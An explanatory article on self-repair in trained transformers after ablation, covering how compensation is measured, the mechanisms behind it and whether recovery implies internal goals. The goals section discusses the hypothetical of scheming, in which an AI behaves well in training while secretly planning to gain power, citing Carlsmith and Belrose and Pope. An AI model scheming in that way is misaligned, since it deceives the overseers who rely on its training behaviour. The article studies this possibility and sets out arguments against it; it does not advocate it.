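# Self-repair after ablation as evidence of goals in trained neural networks

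## What is being claimed when recovery from damage is taken as a sign of a goal?

Self-repair occurs when researchers switch off one part of a trained neural network and other parts partly compensate. This makes it harder to work out what each part does, because it hides the importance of the part they switched off. Self-repair can also suggest that a network has a goal, since a system that reaches the same result after damage looks a little like one pursuing that result. This matters because some arguments about the risks of advanced AI depend on whether trained networks have goals of their own.

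The first known case comes from GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", and it almost always gives that name a higher probability than "John". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced this behavior to a small set of the model's parts. Three of these, which they named Name Mover Heads, do the last step by attending mostly to the name that appears only once and copying it into the prediction. When the researchers switched off all three at once, they were surprised to find that the margin in favor of "Mary" fell by only 5%.

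Other parts of the model had compensated, including eight heads that Wang and colleagues called Backup Name Mover Heads. In the intact model, four of the eight behave much like the Name Movers, while one seems to copy the subject of the clause, which here is John. The backups account for only part of the recovery. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of it to two further heads that make the right name less likely in the intact model and do so less strongly once the Name Movers are removed.

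### Transformers, and what ablation does to them

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer takes in text as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers (12 in GPT-2 small) then works on these vectors. No layer overwrites what it receives. Each one computes something and adds the result, so that a running sum, the residual stream, passes through the network from the first layer to the last. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write the step at layer *l* as

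z_l = z_(l−1) + a_l + m_l

where z is the residual stream at one position in the text, a is what the attention layer adds and m is what the MLP adds. Attention moves information between positions. It consists of separate heads, 12 per layer in GPT-2 small, and each head has one set of weights that determines which earlier tokens it draws on and another that determines what it copies from them. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a block of neurons that works on each position alone. After the last layer the model rescales the summed vector, a step known as normalization, and multiplies it by a matrix that yields one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a final formula turns them into probabilities. The margin in the Mary case is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 sentences of the same type it averaged 3.56.

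A component is any part that an experimenter can switch off separately, such as a whole layer, a head, a neuron, or a direction in activation space. Its direct effect is the amount it adds to a given logit by itself, with all other components fixed. Experimenters can calculate this amount because the final vector is a sum.

Ablating a component means replacing its output with something uninformative and running the rest of the network as usual. Zero is the simplest replacement, but Wang and colleagues got noisy results with it, perhaps because later layers rely on a component's average output as a constant. They instead used the component's average output over sentences with the same grammar and three unrelated names, which removes the information about who is who but keeps the information that a name belongs there. McGrath and colleagues used the component's output on a different prompt,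 as did Rushing and Nanda (2024) in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. The total effect is the resulting change in the logit when everything downstream is free to respond. It is often smaller than the direct effect. This is surprising because the missing output may also have fed later components that now work worse, which should make the total effect at least as large. If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up the other 0.3, which is the compensation.

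The network's weights do not change during such an experiment, so it learns nothing. The text passes through once, and the later layers apply their usual functions to an unusual input. Any apparent response to the damage was already in the weights before the ablation. Compensation can develop over time only through training. Researchers can track this by ablating the same component in successive checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training.

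The effect also occurs in larger models and on ordinary text. McGrath and colleagues ablated whole attention layers in a model with 7 billion parameters and found that later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit where the effect was strongest. Rushing and Nanda found the effect after ablating single heads, on ordinary text, in several families of models, though the repair was partial and varied greatly between prompts. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested models with up to 7 billion parameters and report that components that matter in a robust circuit can go undetected until an intervention makes them necessary.

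### What it would mean for a network to have a goal

The two positions that matter here got their names in a debate about scheming, the possibility that an AI system behaves well in training while secretly planning to gain power. Joe Carlsmith, who wrote a long report on the subject, discussed a "counting argument" for expecting it. According to this argument, many different goals would lead a system to scheme and only a few would lead it to behave well for its own sake, so training is more likely to produce a goal of the first kind. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied that counting possibilities in this way doesn't give their probabilities, because the same reasoning would wrongly predict that neural networks memorize their training data and fail on everything else.

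They then considered a way to save the argument. Perhaps counting is legitimate for whatever is explanatorily fundamental, and perhaps an AI's goals are fundamental in that way. They called this second idea goal realism, according to which a goal is a real internal state that causes the system's behavior. They contrasted it with goal reductionism, the view that talk of goals is "just a way of categorizing certain patterns of behavior". On this view, the system has learned many habits, each triggered by its own circumstances, and people may or may not find it convenient to sum them up as a goal.

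They argue partly that it is inefficient for a network to have a separate "goal slot" and a general engine that pursues whatever goal is in it, because the network has to carry information useful for goals it does not have. Training on a particular task rewards specialization instead. They also argue that we may learn little about what a system does from a goal written explicitly inside it. In their example, a hospital planner asks a language model for many possible plans, scores each with a classifier trained to predict malpractice suits, and picks the plan with the lowest score. If the search is pushed hard enough, it produces a freak plan that fools the classifier, such as having staff clean the operating room forever and never operate, rather than a cunning strategy for avoiding lawsuits. The example is a good one for the study of real networks, because a researcher could find a component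 that scores outcomes and still not know what the whole system pursues, if anything.

Carlsmith objected that reductionism risks leaving out the role that representations of goals play in explaining behavior. When someone buys a ticket to New York because they want to go there, a representation of that goal is part of the explanation of the purchase. Other critics objected that reductionism in general does not favor behavior over mechanism, since one could equally reduce a goal to some arrangement inside the system. Belrose and Pope had foreseen this objection in a footnote. They argued that a goal cannot change without some change in behavior in some possible situation, which suggests that behavior is more basic. But a goal realist can accept the premise. A cause that made no difference in any situation would be a strange sort of cause, so both views should expect goals to depend on possible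 behavior.

The two sides are also closer than the labels suggest. Belrose later described the section on goal realism as "an argument in the alternative", meant to rule out one defense available to readers who still believed in counting arguments. The essay's case against those arguments does not depend on it. Ablation is an early tool for looking inside a network, so it bears on the essay's claim that goal realism is unfalsifiable. A reader pointed out in the discussion that this claim holds only if nobody ever builds tools good enough to see whether such a goal is there.

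A more useful distinction for experiments comes from Carlsmith, in *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*, a section of his scheming report. In a system with clean goal-directedness, the goal is separate from the capabilities that serve it, so replacing the goal puts the same capabilities to work for the new one. In the messy kind, the apparent pursuit of a goal comes from a mix of local heuristics, impulses and tastes, and the goal can't be clearly separated from the skill. Carlsmith connects messiness with what he calls "sphex-ish" behavior, after a wasp famous for its rigid routines. A sphex-ish system seems to pursue a goal until its circumstances change slightly, and then its habits stop serving that goal. He regards this as a matter of degree and places people somewhere in the middle, since they can reason about an unfamiliar task but also reach for a cookie without having decided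 to. AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft, adapts flexibly enough to win but is still brittle in other ways.

Ablation results are harder to interpret in the messy case. A tangle of overlapping heuristics would contain many routes to the same output, so it would often survive the loss of one. A network with redundancy but nothing worth calling a goal would survive it too. Carlsmith's distinction therefore doesn't correspond neatly to whether a network recovers, and anyone who reads recovery as a sign of a goal has to say which sort of goal-directedness they mean.

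The dispute matters for scheming because a schemer behaves well only as a means to something else. Its good behavior depends on a calculation about its future power, and it must be ready to stop behaving well when the time comes. So the hypothesis requires a goal separate from the behavior that training rewarded. Belrose and Pope, who doubt such goals exist, put the chance of scheming arising on its own at perhaps 0.1% or less. Carlsmith takes the possibility much more seriously but agrees that scheming becomes a far stranger hypothesis if models are goal-directed only in a deflationary sense. Evidence that a network holds and protects a goal would bear on this debate, and such evidence would be easy to obtain if recovery after ablation counted as an example of it.

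### The argument in premises

A brief search of the web and preprints found no published statement of the argument that a network's recovery from damage is a sign of a goal. The argument below is an inference someone might draw, laid out to show its weak points, and should not be attributed to any author.

1. When researchers ablate a component that supports an output, the rest of the network makes up part of the loss. (Empirical.)
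2. This compensation grows from checkpoint to checkpoint as training proceeds. (Empirical.)
3. As it grows, the network increasingly resists attempts to remove the output. (Empirical if "resists" means that the output changes less, interpretive if it means more.)
4. The best explanation of the resistance is a goal that the network represents and pursues. (Interpretive.)

The conclusion is that the network has an internal goal, in the goal realist's sense.

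The researchers who discovered and measured self-repair did not take it as a sign of a goal. Wang and colleagues guessed that it came from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. McGrath and colleagues found the effect in a model trained without dropout, and conjectured that training may sometimes break components by accident and so reward robustness anyway. Rushing and Nanda point to iterative inference, the speculative view that successive layers keep refining one prediction. Even for agents trained by reinforcement learning, which people readily describe as having goals, the explanation has not relied on goals. *How Do You Act?* (2020) reports that on one control task an agent usually performed as well as before with up to half of a layer's units switched off, and suggests that the network had spare capacity or stored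 the same information twice. Researchers who do look for goals inside a model can do so without studying self-repair. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) had a language model navigate a grid, inserted activations from runs in which the goal was somewhere else, and checked whether the model's next move changed.

Of the four premises, the claim that networks compensate for damage is well supported, as long as it isn't taken to mean full recovery. Measurements on a finished model cannot establish the separate claim that compensation grows across checkpoints.

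The word "resists" can mislead because it has two possible meanings. It may mean only that the output changes less than expected, which is already what compensation means. It may also mean that something in the network detects the intervention and acts against it, which a curve of compensation against training time could not show by itself. The field's vocabulary makes it easy to move from the first meaning to the second, because "repair", "backup" and "Hydra" (the mythical beast that grew new heads when someone cut one off) all describe a process by the purpose it would serve.

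The goal reading does have one real attraction. As McGrath and colleagues remark, compensation protects the model against a kind of damage it will never meet in use, and so looks like a waste of parameters. Something ought to explain why it is there. But a puzzle about origins is not yet support for one answer to it, and the same authors describe a toy network that shows how little recovery requires. Its output y is the sum of a component x, which normally equals the input u, and a backup f:

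y = x + f, where f = 0 if x = u, and f = u otherwise

When a component's output is set to zero, a backup that supplies the missing contribution can leave the network's output unchanged. A rule with two cases is enough to produce this complete recovery. Recovery is therefore evidence for a goal only to the extent that a goal makes it more likely than rival explanations do. The rivals are redundancy, normalization, components that were already opposing each other, and side effects of training methods such as dropout. Several of these directly predict recovery.

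Anyone who takes recovery as a sign of a goal must also say what the goal is. In the Mary case, the model's preference for "Mary" survives the ablation, and the obvious candidates, preferring "Mary" or more generally predicting the next word well, only restate that behavior. A goal reductionist can accept that networks compensate, that they do so more as training goes on and that their outputs become harder to remove. The reductionist can even call the result a goal, because on that view a goal is a summary of such facts. The same data can support goal realism only if an experimenter could identify the goal apart from the output it is supposed to explain.

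## How is compensation after an ablation measured, and how much of it is there?

Published estimates of compensation range from almost none of the lost effect to more than all of it. This spread is partly due to real differences between networks, and partly to how experimenters remove a component and estimate the effect its removal would have had without compensation.

### Three ways to remove a component

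Zero ablation replaces a component's output with a vector of zeros, mean ablation with the component's average output over a set of texts, and resample ablation with its output on another text, picked at random. A single donor text may be a poor choice, so experimenters repeat the run with several donors and average the results. McGrath and colleagues used 15. Mean and resample ablation can give different results because mean ablation averages the vectors and runs the network once, while resample ablation runs the network once per donor and averages the results.

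Zero ablation is often the harshest form of removal, because later layers may depend on the constant part of a component's output. As *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains, zeroing a component that is irrelevant to a task can therefore disrupt later ones that matter. That work aimed to cut a model down to the parts that one task needs, and with zero ablation it had to keep more parts to preserve performance. Mean ablation is gentler because the average output still carries whatever the texts have in common. McGrath and colleagues consider resampling probably the most principled choice, since every replacement is a vector that the network produced. Even then, as Rushing and Nanda point out, an ablation can put the network into a combination of internal states that no text would cause.

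The choice of ablation method also affects how much compensation appears. Rushing and Nanda compared the three methods on one attention head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. The final normalization step divides the summed vector by a number proportional to its length, so an ablation that shortens the vector boosts everything that remains. On the tokens where this head mattered most, the boost appeared in 91% of cases with resampling, 99% with the mean and 100% with zeros. For another head in this model, zero ablation sometimes raised the score of the right token even though the head had been supporting that token. An experimenter who used only zeros could have concluded that the network more than made up the loss. The difference isn't always this large. For one head in GPT-2 small, all three methods changed the normalization by similar amounts.

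The Mary case gives a rough idea of how much the ablation method matters. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation and reported a 5% fall in the margin. When Gong and colleagues zeroed the three Name Mover Heads, the margin fell by 0.28 from 2.57, or about 11%. The two teams also used different sentences, so the method may not explain the whole difference, but anyone quoting either number should say how the experimenters got it.

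Replacing a component's output can itself do damage by passing false information to later layers. If a head's output normally encodes which name appears once, and the replacement comes from a text about somebody else, later layers will use the wrong name. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) calls this spoofing. To address it, the paper replaces the output with the constant vector that damages the model's predictions least. Any further damage under zero, mean or resample ablation must come from the replacement, so all three tend to overstate how much a component matters.

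Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, take the criticism further. They gave language models pairs of statements that differ in a single fact, one true and one false, and asked for a verdict. Suppose a neuron that helps with the verdict has an activation of *a* on one statement and *a′* on its partner. The midpoint between them is *m* and the difference *a′* − *a* is Δ. An experimenter who sets the neuron to some value *v* has then given it a dose of

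λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron unchanged, a dose of 0 removes everything it conveys about which statement is true, and a dose of −1 makes it convey the opposite answer. For example, if a neuron's activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, the midpoint is 2 and Δ is −2. Setting the neuron to zero then gives a dose of −2, which reverses the signal and doubles its strength instead of deleting it as the experimenter intended.

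Mean ablation gives an average dose near 0 across a balanced set of statements, but it can overshoot badly in individual pairs with little contrast, where Ahmad and colleagues found doses as large as 5.1 in either direction. Resampling from an even mix of true and false statements leaves the signal alone about half the time and inverts it otherwise. The experimenter doesn't choose the dose in any of the three methods, so some of the variation in compensation between prompts may come from differences in how much the ablation removed.

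### Calculating what the network made up

The calculation starts from the total and direct effects, which McGrath and colleagues define in notation borrowed from the study of causes. Let *Y* be the logit of some token on a text *u*, and let *Z* be a component whose output the experimenter changes to *z′*. The total effect is

TE = Y(u | do(Z = z′)) − Y(u)

where "do" means that the experimenter sets the value by hand and lets everything downstream respond. The direct effect is

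DE = Y(u | do(Z = z′, M = m(u))) − Y(u)

where *M* stands for all the other components and *m(u)* for the values they had in the intact network. These formulas give the change caused by an ablation, so removing a helpful component produces a negative number. Rushing and Nanda instead use "direct effect" for the amount a component contributes to begin with, which is how the term appears in the rest of this section. They write ΔDE for the change in it.

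In practice, the experimenter can multiply the component's own output by the weights for the token in question and apply the normalization factor from the intact run, instead of holding every other component in place. Both teams first subtract the average logit from every logit, because adding the same amount to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Only components that write to the last position in the text can directly affect the next token. Other components can affect it only through later attention heads. Early layers also tend to prepare information for later ones, and McGrath and colleagues found that ablating early layers had large total effects although their direct effects were close to zero. The usual measure of compensation is of little use for such layers because they have hardly any direct effect to restore.

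Rushing and Nanda define compensation as

compensation = Δlogit − ΔDE

The head in the earlier example adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. Resampling replaces its output with an unrelated one, whose direct effect is usually near zero, so ΔDE is about −0.5. If the logit falls by 0.2, compensation is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, and the compensated fraction is 0.3 / 0.5, or 60%.

The sign of the result needs care, as a few variations on the example show.

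| Original direct effect | Change in logit | Compensation | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | −0.2 | +0.3 | The network makes up part of the loss |
| +0.5 | +0.1 | +0.6 | Overcorrection: the token scores higher than before the ablation |
| +0.5 | −0.8 | −0.3 | Breakage: later components work worse without the head |
| −0.5 | +0.2 | −0.3 | The head opposed the token, and the network restores part of that opposition |

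The last two rows have the same compensation value but describe different events. Rushing and Nanda count a negative value as compensation only when the component's original direct effect was also negative. Otherwise, they call it downstream breakage and exclude it.

The formula gives a net figure. If some later heads add 1.0 to the right token's logit after an ablation and others subtract 0.7, compensation is 0.3, the same as if a single head had added 0.3 and nothing else had changed. The figure can therefore be low even when later heads change a lot, including in ways that raise the right token's logit.

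A high figure can also be misleading, because the direct effect includes output that later components would have cancelled anyway. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that adjacent layers partly reverse each other in five of seven families of language models, even with nothing ablated. If a component adds 1.0 and a later one routinely cancels 0.7 of it, removing the first lowers the total by only 0.3. The formula then gives compensation of 0.7, although no other component has taken over the first one's role.

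### The two founding studies

McGrath and colleagues studied a 7-billion-parameter model with the same design as DeepMind's language model Chinchilla. Their prompts were factual statements with the last part missing, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which the model should complete with "baseball". They first ranked layers by importance in two ways, by direct effect and by the effect of ablation. The rankings agreed poorly except in late layers, and on most prompts a layer's direct effect was larger than the damage from removing it.

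To find out why, they ablated every attention layer and every MLP layer, one at a time, on all 1,209 prompts. Each time, they recorded the direct effect of every later layer on the token that the intact model had ranked first, before and after the ablation. Compensation was the sum of the changes. For an ablated attention layer *k* in this 32-layer model, that is

compensation = Σ ΔDE(a_l) for l = k+1 to 32, plus Σ ΔDE(m_l) for l = k to 32

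where *a_l* and *m_l* are the outputs of the attention and MLP parts of layer *l*. The second sum starts at *k* because the MLP comes after the attention layer within the same block. Unlike Rushing and Nanda's subtraction, this sum has no separate term for normalization.

The response was often concentrated in particular layers. In the plotted examples, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the answer after an earlier attention layer was ablated, while the other attention layers barely changed. Many later MLP layers, which had been lowering the answer's score, lowered it less. Together, these two responses produced the 70% recovery at middle layers mentioned earlier.

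McGrath and colleagues also fitted a straight line to each layer's results, plotting the compensation for the layer's loss against its direct effect. The slope was below one for every layer after layer 13, so on average each extra unit of direct effect came with less than one unit of extra compensation, and ablation still made the output worse. The line fitted best at layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variance.

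The 92% measures how predictable the network's response was, not how much of the damage it repaired. If a network made up exactly one tenth of the loss on every prompt, the line would explain 100% of the variance even though nine tenths of the loss remained. The result at layer 23 is good evidence that compensation closely follows the size of the loss, at least for that layer and for prompts of this kind. The 70% figure measures how much of the loss is recovered, and it holds only for the middle of the network.

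Rushing and Nanda tested whether the effect also occurs outside such a narrow setting by ablating single heads on ordinary text. In Pythia-1B, they ablated each head in turn on a million tokens from the Pile, the model's training data, and measured the change in the logit of the actual next token. For many heads, the average fall in the logit was smaller than the head's direct effect. This was true even in the last layer, where only the final normalization can compensate because no attention or MLP layer follows. They also found compensation in GPT-2, Llama and other Pythia models, mostly for heads in later layers.

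Averaging over all tokens can be misleading because a typical head matters on very few of them. So when comparing models, Rushing and Nanda used only the 2% of tokens on which each head had its largest direct effect. On those tokens, compensation was still partial and varied a good deal between heads in the same layer.

Compensation differed even more from token to token. Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 individual tokens for each of four heads in Pythia-410M. For two of the heads, the network clearly compensated on average, but on individual tokens it could make up almost none of the loss or far more than all of it. One head had large direct effects, but they had no clear relation to what happened when the head was ablated. Rushing and Nanda conclude that a neat rule, such as late heads always being 70% repaired, is plainly false. They doubt that compensation has any single explanation.

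This noise makes percentages unreliable. Suppose a head contributes 0.01 to a token's logit, and the logit rises by 0.05 through noise when the head is ablated. The measured compensation is 0.06, or 600% of the head's contribution. A few such tokens can distort an average. Rushing and Nanda kept only tokens with large direct effects and, when they did report a percentage, counted values below 0 as 0 and values above 100 as 100. They warn that both steps change the result substantially. It is safer to average the direct effects and the compensation separately across tokens and then divide, though this still hides the variation between tokens.

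Both studies found that compensation occurs and is usually incomplete. They differ on how regular it is, which may be partly due to their designs. One study removed whole attention layers, each containing many heads, and used factual prompts, which all require similar processing. The other removed single heads and used ordinary text, so its ablations were smaller and its text more varied.

### Measurements on newer models

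The most detailed recent figures come from *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* by Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), who again used sentences like the Mary example. They zeroed the heads that retrieve the right name in six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. All six models were trained on the same data in the same order, so they differ mainly in size. When the ten most important retrieval heads were zeroed, the compensated fraction fell from about 80% in the smallest model to about 29% in the largest.

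However, ablating ten heads did not damage every model equally, because the heads' combined direct effect ranged from about 1.3 to 3.7 logits. Gupta and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison in which they adjusted the ablation until each model lost roughly 0.8 logits of direct effect, and tested it on 2,000 new sentences. The percentages below are calculated from their averages.

| Pythia model | Direct effect removed | Fall in the margin | Compensated fraction |
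|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 (a rise) | 108% |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 (a rise) | 128% |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 (a rise) | 104% |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% |

The three smallest models overcorrected: their preference for the right name was slightly stronger than it had been with all their heads working. The three largest recovered less than half of the loss. Most of the drop in compensation falls between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. Each size is represented by only one trained model, so the exact place of the drop may be an accident of those training runs.

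The fraction of the loss that a model compensates for also depends on how much is ablated. The smallest model compensated for about 80% of the loss when ten heads were removed and for more than 100% when the damage was smaller, so a compensation percentage means little without the size of the loss.

All six intact models rank the right name above the wrong one on at least 99% of the sentences, so better performance on the task doesn't explain why the smaller ones recover better. This pattern makes it hard to treat recovery as a measure of how strongly a network pursues an outcome, because the 410-million-parameter model would then count as pursuing "Mary" more strongly than a model almost thirty times its size.

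Gupta and colleagues also show that compensation can be larger than the net change suggests. In the 12-billion-parameter model, changes in the other attention heads reduced the damage by a net 0.07 logits, excluding the heads that normally lower the right name's score. But when the researchers forced the 34 heads with the most helpful responses to keep their original outputs after the ablation, the damage grew by 0.30 logits, so these heads had been helping to protect the answer. Opposing changes elsewhere may have cancelled much of the benefit, but the researchers have not yet tested this.

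Compensation can also occur when a component is damaged rather than deleted. Companies often store a model's weights at lower precision to save memory, which is called quantization. When Gupta and colleagues crudely quantized ten retrieval heads in the smallest Pythia model, the heads lost 1.70 logits of direct effect, but the margin fell by only 0.54. With a more careful method, the share of the loss that reached the output rose from 55% in the smallest Pythia model to 91% in the largest, though not steadily. In Meta's OPT models, it rose from 41% to 98%, so the largest one tested showed almost no compensation.

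McGrath and colleagues found 70% recovery in a model of 7 billion parameters, while the Pythia model closest to it in size recovered only 32%. The two numbers do not measure the same thing. McGrath's earlier experiment removed whole layers, used resampled outputs instead of zeros, and followed a single token's logit instead of a margin between two names. It also tested recall of facts from training, while the Mary sentences contain the answer. Neither number is a general rate of recovery for models of that size. It is also unclear whether the decline continues in the much larger commercial models in use today.

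Some newer studies measure what survives an ablation without calculating direct effects. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) examines induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated sequence by finding what followed the earlier occurrence. Ablating the five strongest induction heads removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the models' gain from this ability, with the lowest figure in GPT-2 large. Rushing and Nanda had the impression that networks do not compensate for the loss of induction heads. The newer result need not contradict them, since a large model may have many other heads already doing the same job at full strength, so that little is lost even if no other part of the model changes its behavior.

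Gong and colleagues get around this problem by ablating components together. Removing two groups of heads should do about as much damage as the two separate removals added together if the groups do unrelated work, and more if one group can take over for the other. In GPT-2 small, removing the three Name Mover Heads together with their eight known backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. The same logic can be used to search for backup components. The experimenter measures each head's importance in the intact network, measures it again with the main heads removed, and looks for heads whose importance has grown.

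This search also helps to settle whether compensation is a response to a particular loss or to any disturbance of similar size. Gong and colleagues looked for other sets of three heads whose removal hurt the output about as much as removing the Name Movers. Removing those sets did not bring out the known backups. The score for identifying the backups, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, dropped from about 0.94 to 0.40. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports a similar result in a network that processes images, where compensation depended on what the missing block had computed and not on the size of the disturbance. Its controls disturbed the network as strongly and in the same place as a real ablation, but in a way unrelated to the block's computation.

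Compensation is often specific to what is missing. This makes it look more purposeful than general robustness would, but we would also expect the same specificity if several parts of the network read the same information and do similar work.

### Scores for one token and success at a task

All the language-model measurements that report a compensated fraction use the score of one next token or the gap between the scores of two. A change in score may not change the model's answer. For example, the margin between "Mary" and "John" can shrink by half and still leave "Mary" ahead. In GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, Gupta and colleagues removed so many retrieval heads that simple subtraction put the margin below zero, yet the model still favored the right name on average. That recovery affected the answer, but a recovery of the same size would not have done so in a model whose margin stayed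 above zero without it.

Rushing and Nanda describe their focus on direct effects as a strong limitation and don't know whether their findings extend to other measures of what a head does. Ahmad and colleagues likewise studied a single answer token and leave open what happens when a model writes at length. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports experiments that ablated sets of attention heads chosen for their effect on one target probability, and also counted correct answers on 15 test items. Intact models got a median of 8.5 items right, and the damaged ones got 4. Restoring all the heads raised the median to 8, while restoring only the most useful head of those tested raised it to 5.5. The target probability alone did not show whether the answers had recovered. Because the heads themselves were restored, the study does not measure compensation, but it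 gives a reason not to treat one probability as a summary of performance.

The usual experiments also leave out effects that develop as a model generates text. Rushing and Nanda ran their models on existing text, so after each prediction the model received the real next word, whatever it had predicted. An early mistake could not cause later ones, and the model had no chance to correct it.

A test on a task with many steps could give the opposite result from a test on one token. Suppose a model is directing a robot, and an ablation makes it output "left" where it would have output "right", but the robot still reaches the same room by another corridor. The logit for "right" fell and didn't recover, so the compensated fraction at that step could be zero even though the task succeeded. Another model might recover 95% of the lost logit at every step and still fail, because a small remaining error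 at one junction sent the robot into the wrong room.

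## Which mechanisms inside the network produce the compensation?

A compensated fraction measures the size of a recovery, which can have several causes. When a network makes up 60% of a lost head's direct effect, another head may have started doing the lost head's work, a component that had been lowering the right answer's score may have stopped doing so, or a change of scale may have enlarged the remaining components' outputs. The cause matters for the question of goals because the network rebuilds a lost function only if another component takes over the lost head's work. Researchers have evidence for each mechanism but disagree about how much each contributes.

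### Normalization

The simplest mechanism is the final normalization, which divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to its length and requires no response from any head or neuron. Suppose an experimenter ablates a head in the last layer of a model where only this division comes afterwards. Let S be the factor in the intact run and S′ the factor after the ablation. Rushing and Nanda write the resulting change in a token's logit as

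Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. The first term rescales the score that the token already had, and the second is the loss, which the model also rescales. If the ablation shortens the residual stream, S/S′ is greater than 1 and the first term offsets part of the loss.

For example, if a token has a logit of 10, a head loses a direct effect of 0.5, and the ratio is 1.02, then the first term adds 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 and the second subtracts 1.02 × 0.5 = 0.51. The logit falls by 0.31, so the compensation is 0.19, or 38% of the lost effect, even though the outputs of all other components are unchanged.

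A change of only 2% can matter this much because a token's logit is usually far larger than one head's contribution to it. Rushing and Nanda note that in many models a direct effect above 1 is already significant and effects as large as 4 are rare, while two tokens' logits can differ by 10 or more.

Ablating a head tends to shorten the residual stream because components that support the same token often write in similar directions, and an unrelated replacement is unlikely to restore the lost length. The effect should be strongest where the ablated head strongly supports the right token, since other components are then probably supporting it too. Researchers usually measure compensation on those tokens, which makes normalization look more important than it would on average text.

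Unlike a replacement, rescaling cannot change the order of the tokens' scores, because in the equation above it multiplies every score by the same number. If an ablation has put "John" above "Mary", normalization will leave "John" above "Mary".

Rushing and Nanda estimated normalization's contribution by adding up the changes in the direct effects of all later heads and MLP layers and attributing the rest of the compensation to normalization. On the tokens where each head mattered most, normalization restored around 30% of the head's direct effect, averaged across many layers. They treat this number as a rough indication, partly because they had to limit each token's percentage to between 0 and 100. Elsewhere they describe the 30% as a share of the compensation, which is a different quantity. If a network restored 60% of a lost effect and normalization accounted for half of that, normalization's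 share would be 30% of the direct effect but 50% of the compensation.

Rushing and Nanda had first assumed that models repaired themselves intentionally, but this finding changed their view. The compensation from normalization looked more like a side effect of the model's arithmetic. They now think many other instances of compensation may also be side effects of putting a network into an unnatural state, though they don't claim to have shown this for all of them.

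### Opposition that ends with its target

Some components of an intact transformer lower the score of an answer while others raise it. Researchers call this erasure when a later component partly cancels an earlier one in response to its output. Removing the earlier component then also removes the cancellation, which Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure. If something further upstream caused both effects instead, the later component would still lower the score after the earlier one was removed.

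McGrath and colleagues observed erasure in whole MLP layers near the end of their model. Rushing and Nanda looked for it in single neurons by ablating a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M. They took the tokens on which that layer compensated most and, for each token, found the neuron that contributed most to the compensation. This neuron had typically lowered the right token's score in the intact model, and it lowered the score less after the ablation. The layer as a whole had almost always raised the score. Measuring only the layer's total would therefore show the layer raising the score more after the ablation, and would miss that the largest single change typically came from a neuron lowering the score less.

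A few neurons can account for much of the compensation. Each MLP layer of the language model Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, yet in over 40% of cases a single neuron made up for at least a tenth of the ablated head's direct effect. The neurons responsible vary from prompt to prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of the tokens tested.

Erasure explains only part of an MLP layer's response. Rushing and Nanda suspect that about 40% of the neurons in the final layer change by small amounts that largely cancel out. In Llama-7B, only the neuron with the largest response was on average an erasing neuron, so the other neurons with large responses must have compensated in some other way.

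Attention heads can also produce this kind of compensation. *Copy Suppression* describes a head in the eleventh layer of GPT-2 small that lowers a token's score when earlier layers favor it and it has already appeared in the text. In the Mary sentence, the Name Mover Heads raise the score of "Mary", and the suppressing head then attends to the earlier "Mary" and lowers the score. When an experimenter removes the Name Movers, the prediction of "Mary" is weaker, so the head attends to the name less and suppresses it less. This head and a similar one in the next layer account for the 39% of the recovery mentioned earlier.

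In both erasure and copy suppression, the network regains part of the score without rebuilding what the ablation removed. The recovery is poor evidence for a goal of predicting "Mary", because the components that produce it had been lowering the score for "Mary" before the ablation.

### Backup heads in the Mary circuit

The backup heads in GPT-2 small are better candidates for rebuilding a lost function. When Gong and colleagues ablated the three Name Movers, the margin of 2.57 fell by only 0.28, and the combined direct contribution of the eight known backups roughly tripled, from 0.57 to 1.68. The backups' contribution grew as the researchers removed more of the Name Movers, while that of randomly chosen heads did not.

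To test whether the output depended on the backups' larger contribution, Gong and colleagues removed the Name Movers again while holding the backups' outputs at their values in the intact model. This lowered the margin by another 0.57, which shows that the change in the backups had helped preserve it. The drop was only about half of the 1.11 that the backups had added, perhaps because other components responded when the backups could not.

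Rushing and Nanda report that the backups also copy names in ordinary text with nothing ablated, so they do not acquire a new skill when the Name Movers are ablated. In another experiment, the researchers gave the backups the residual stream that the Name Movers read, which is equivalent to removing all the heads and MLP layers in between, and the backups started copying names. Both groups of heads therefore seem to respond to the same cue, and something that the intervening components write normally keeps the backups from acting on it.

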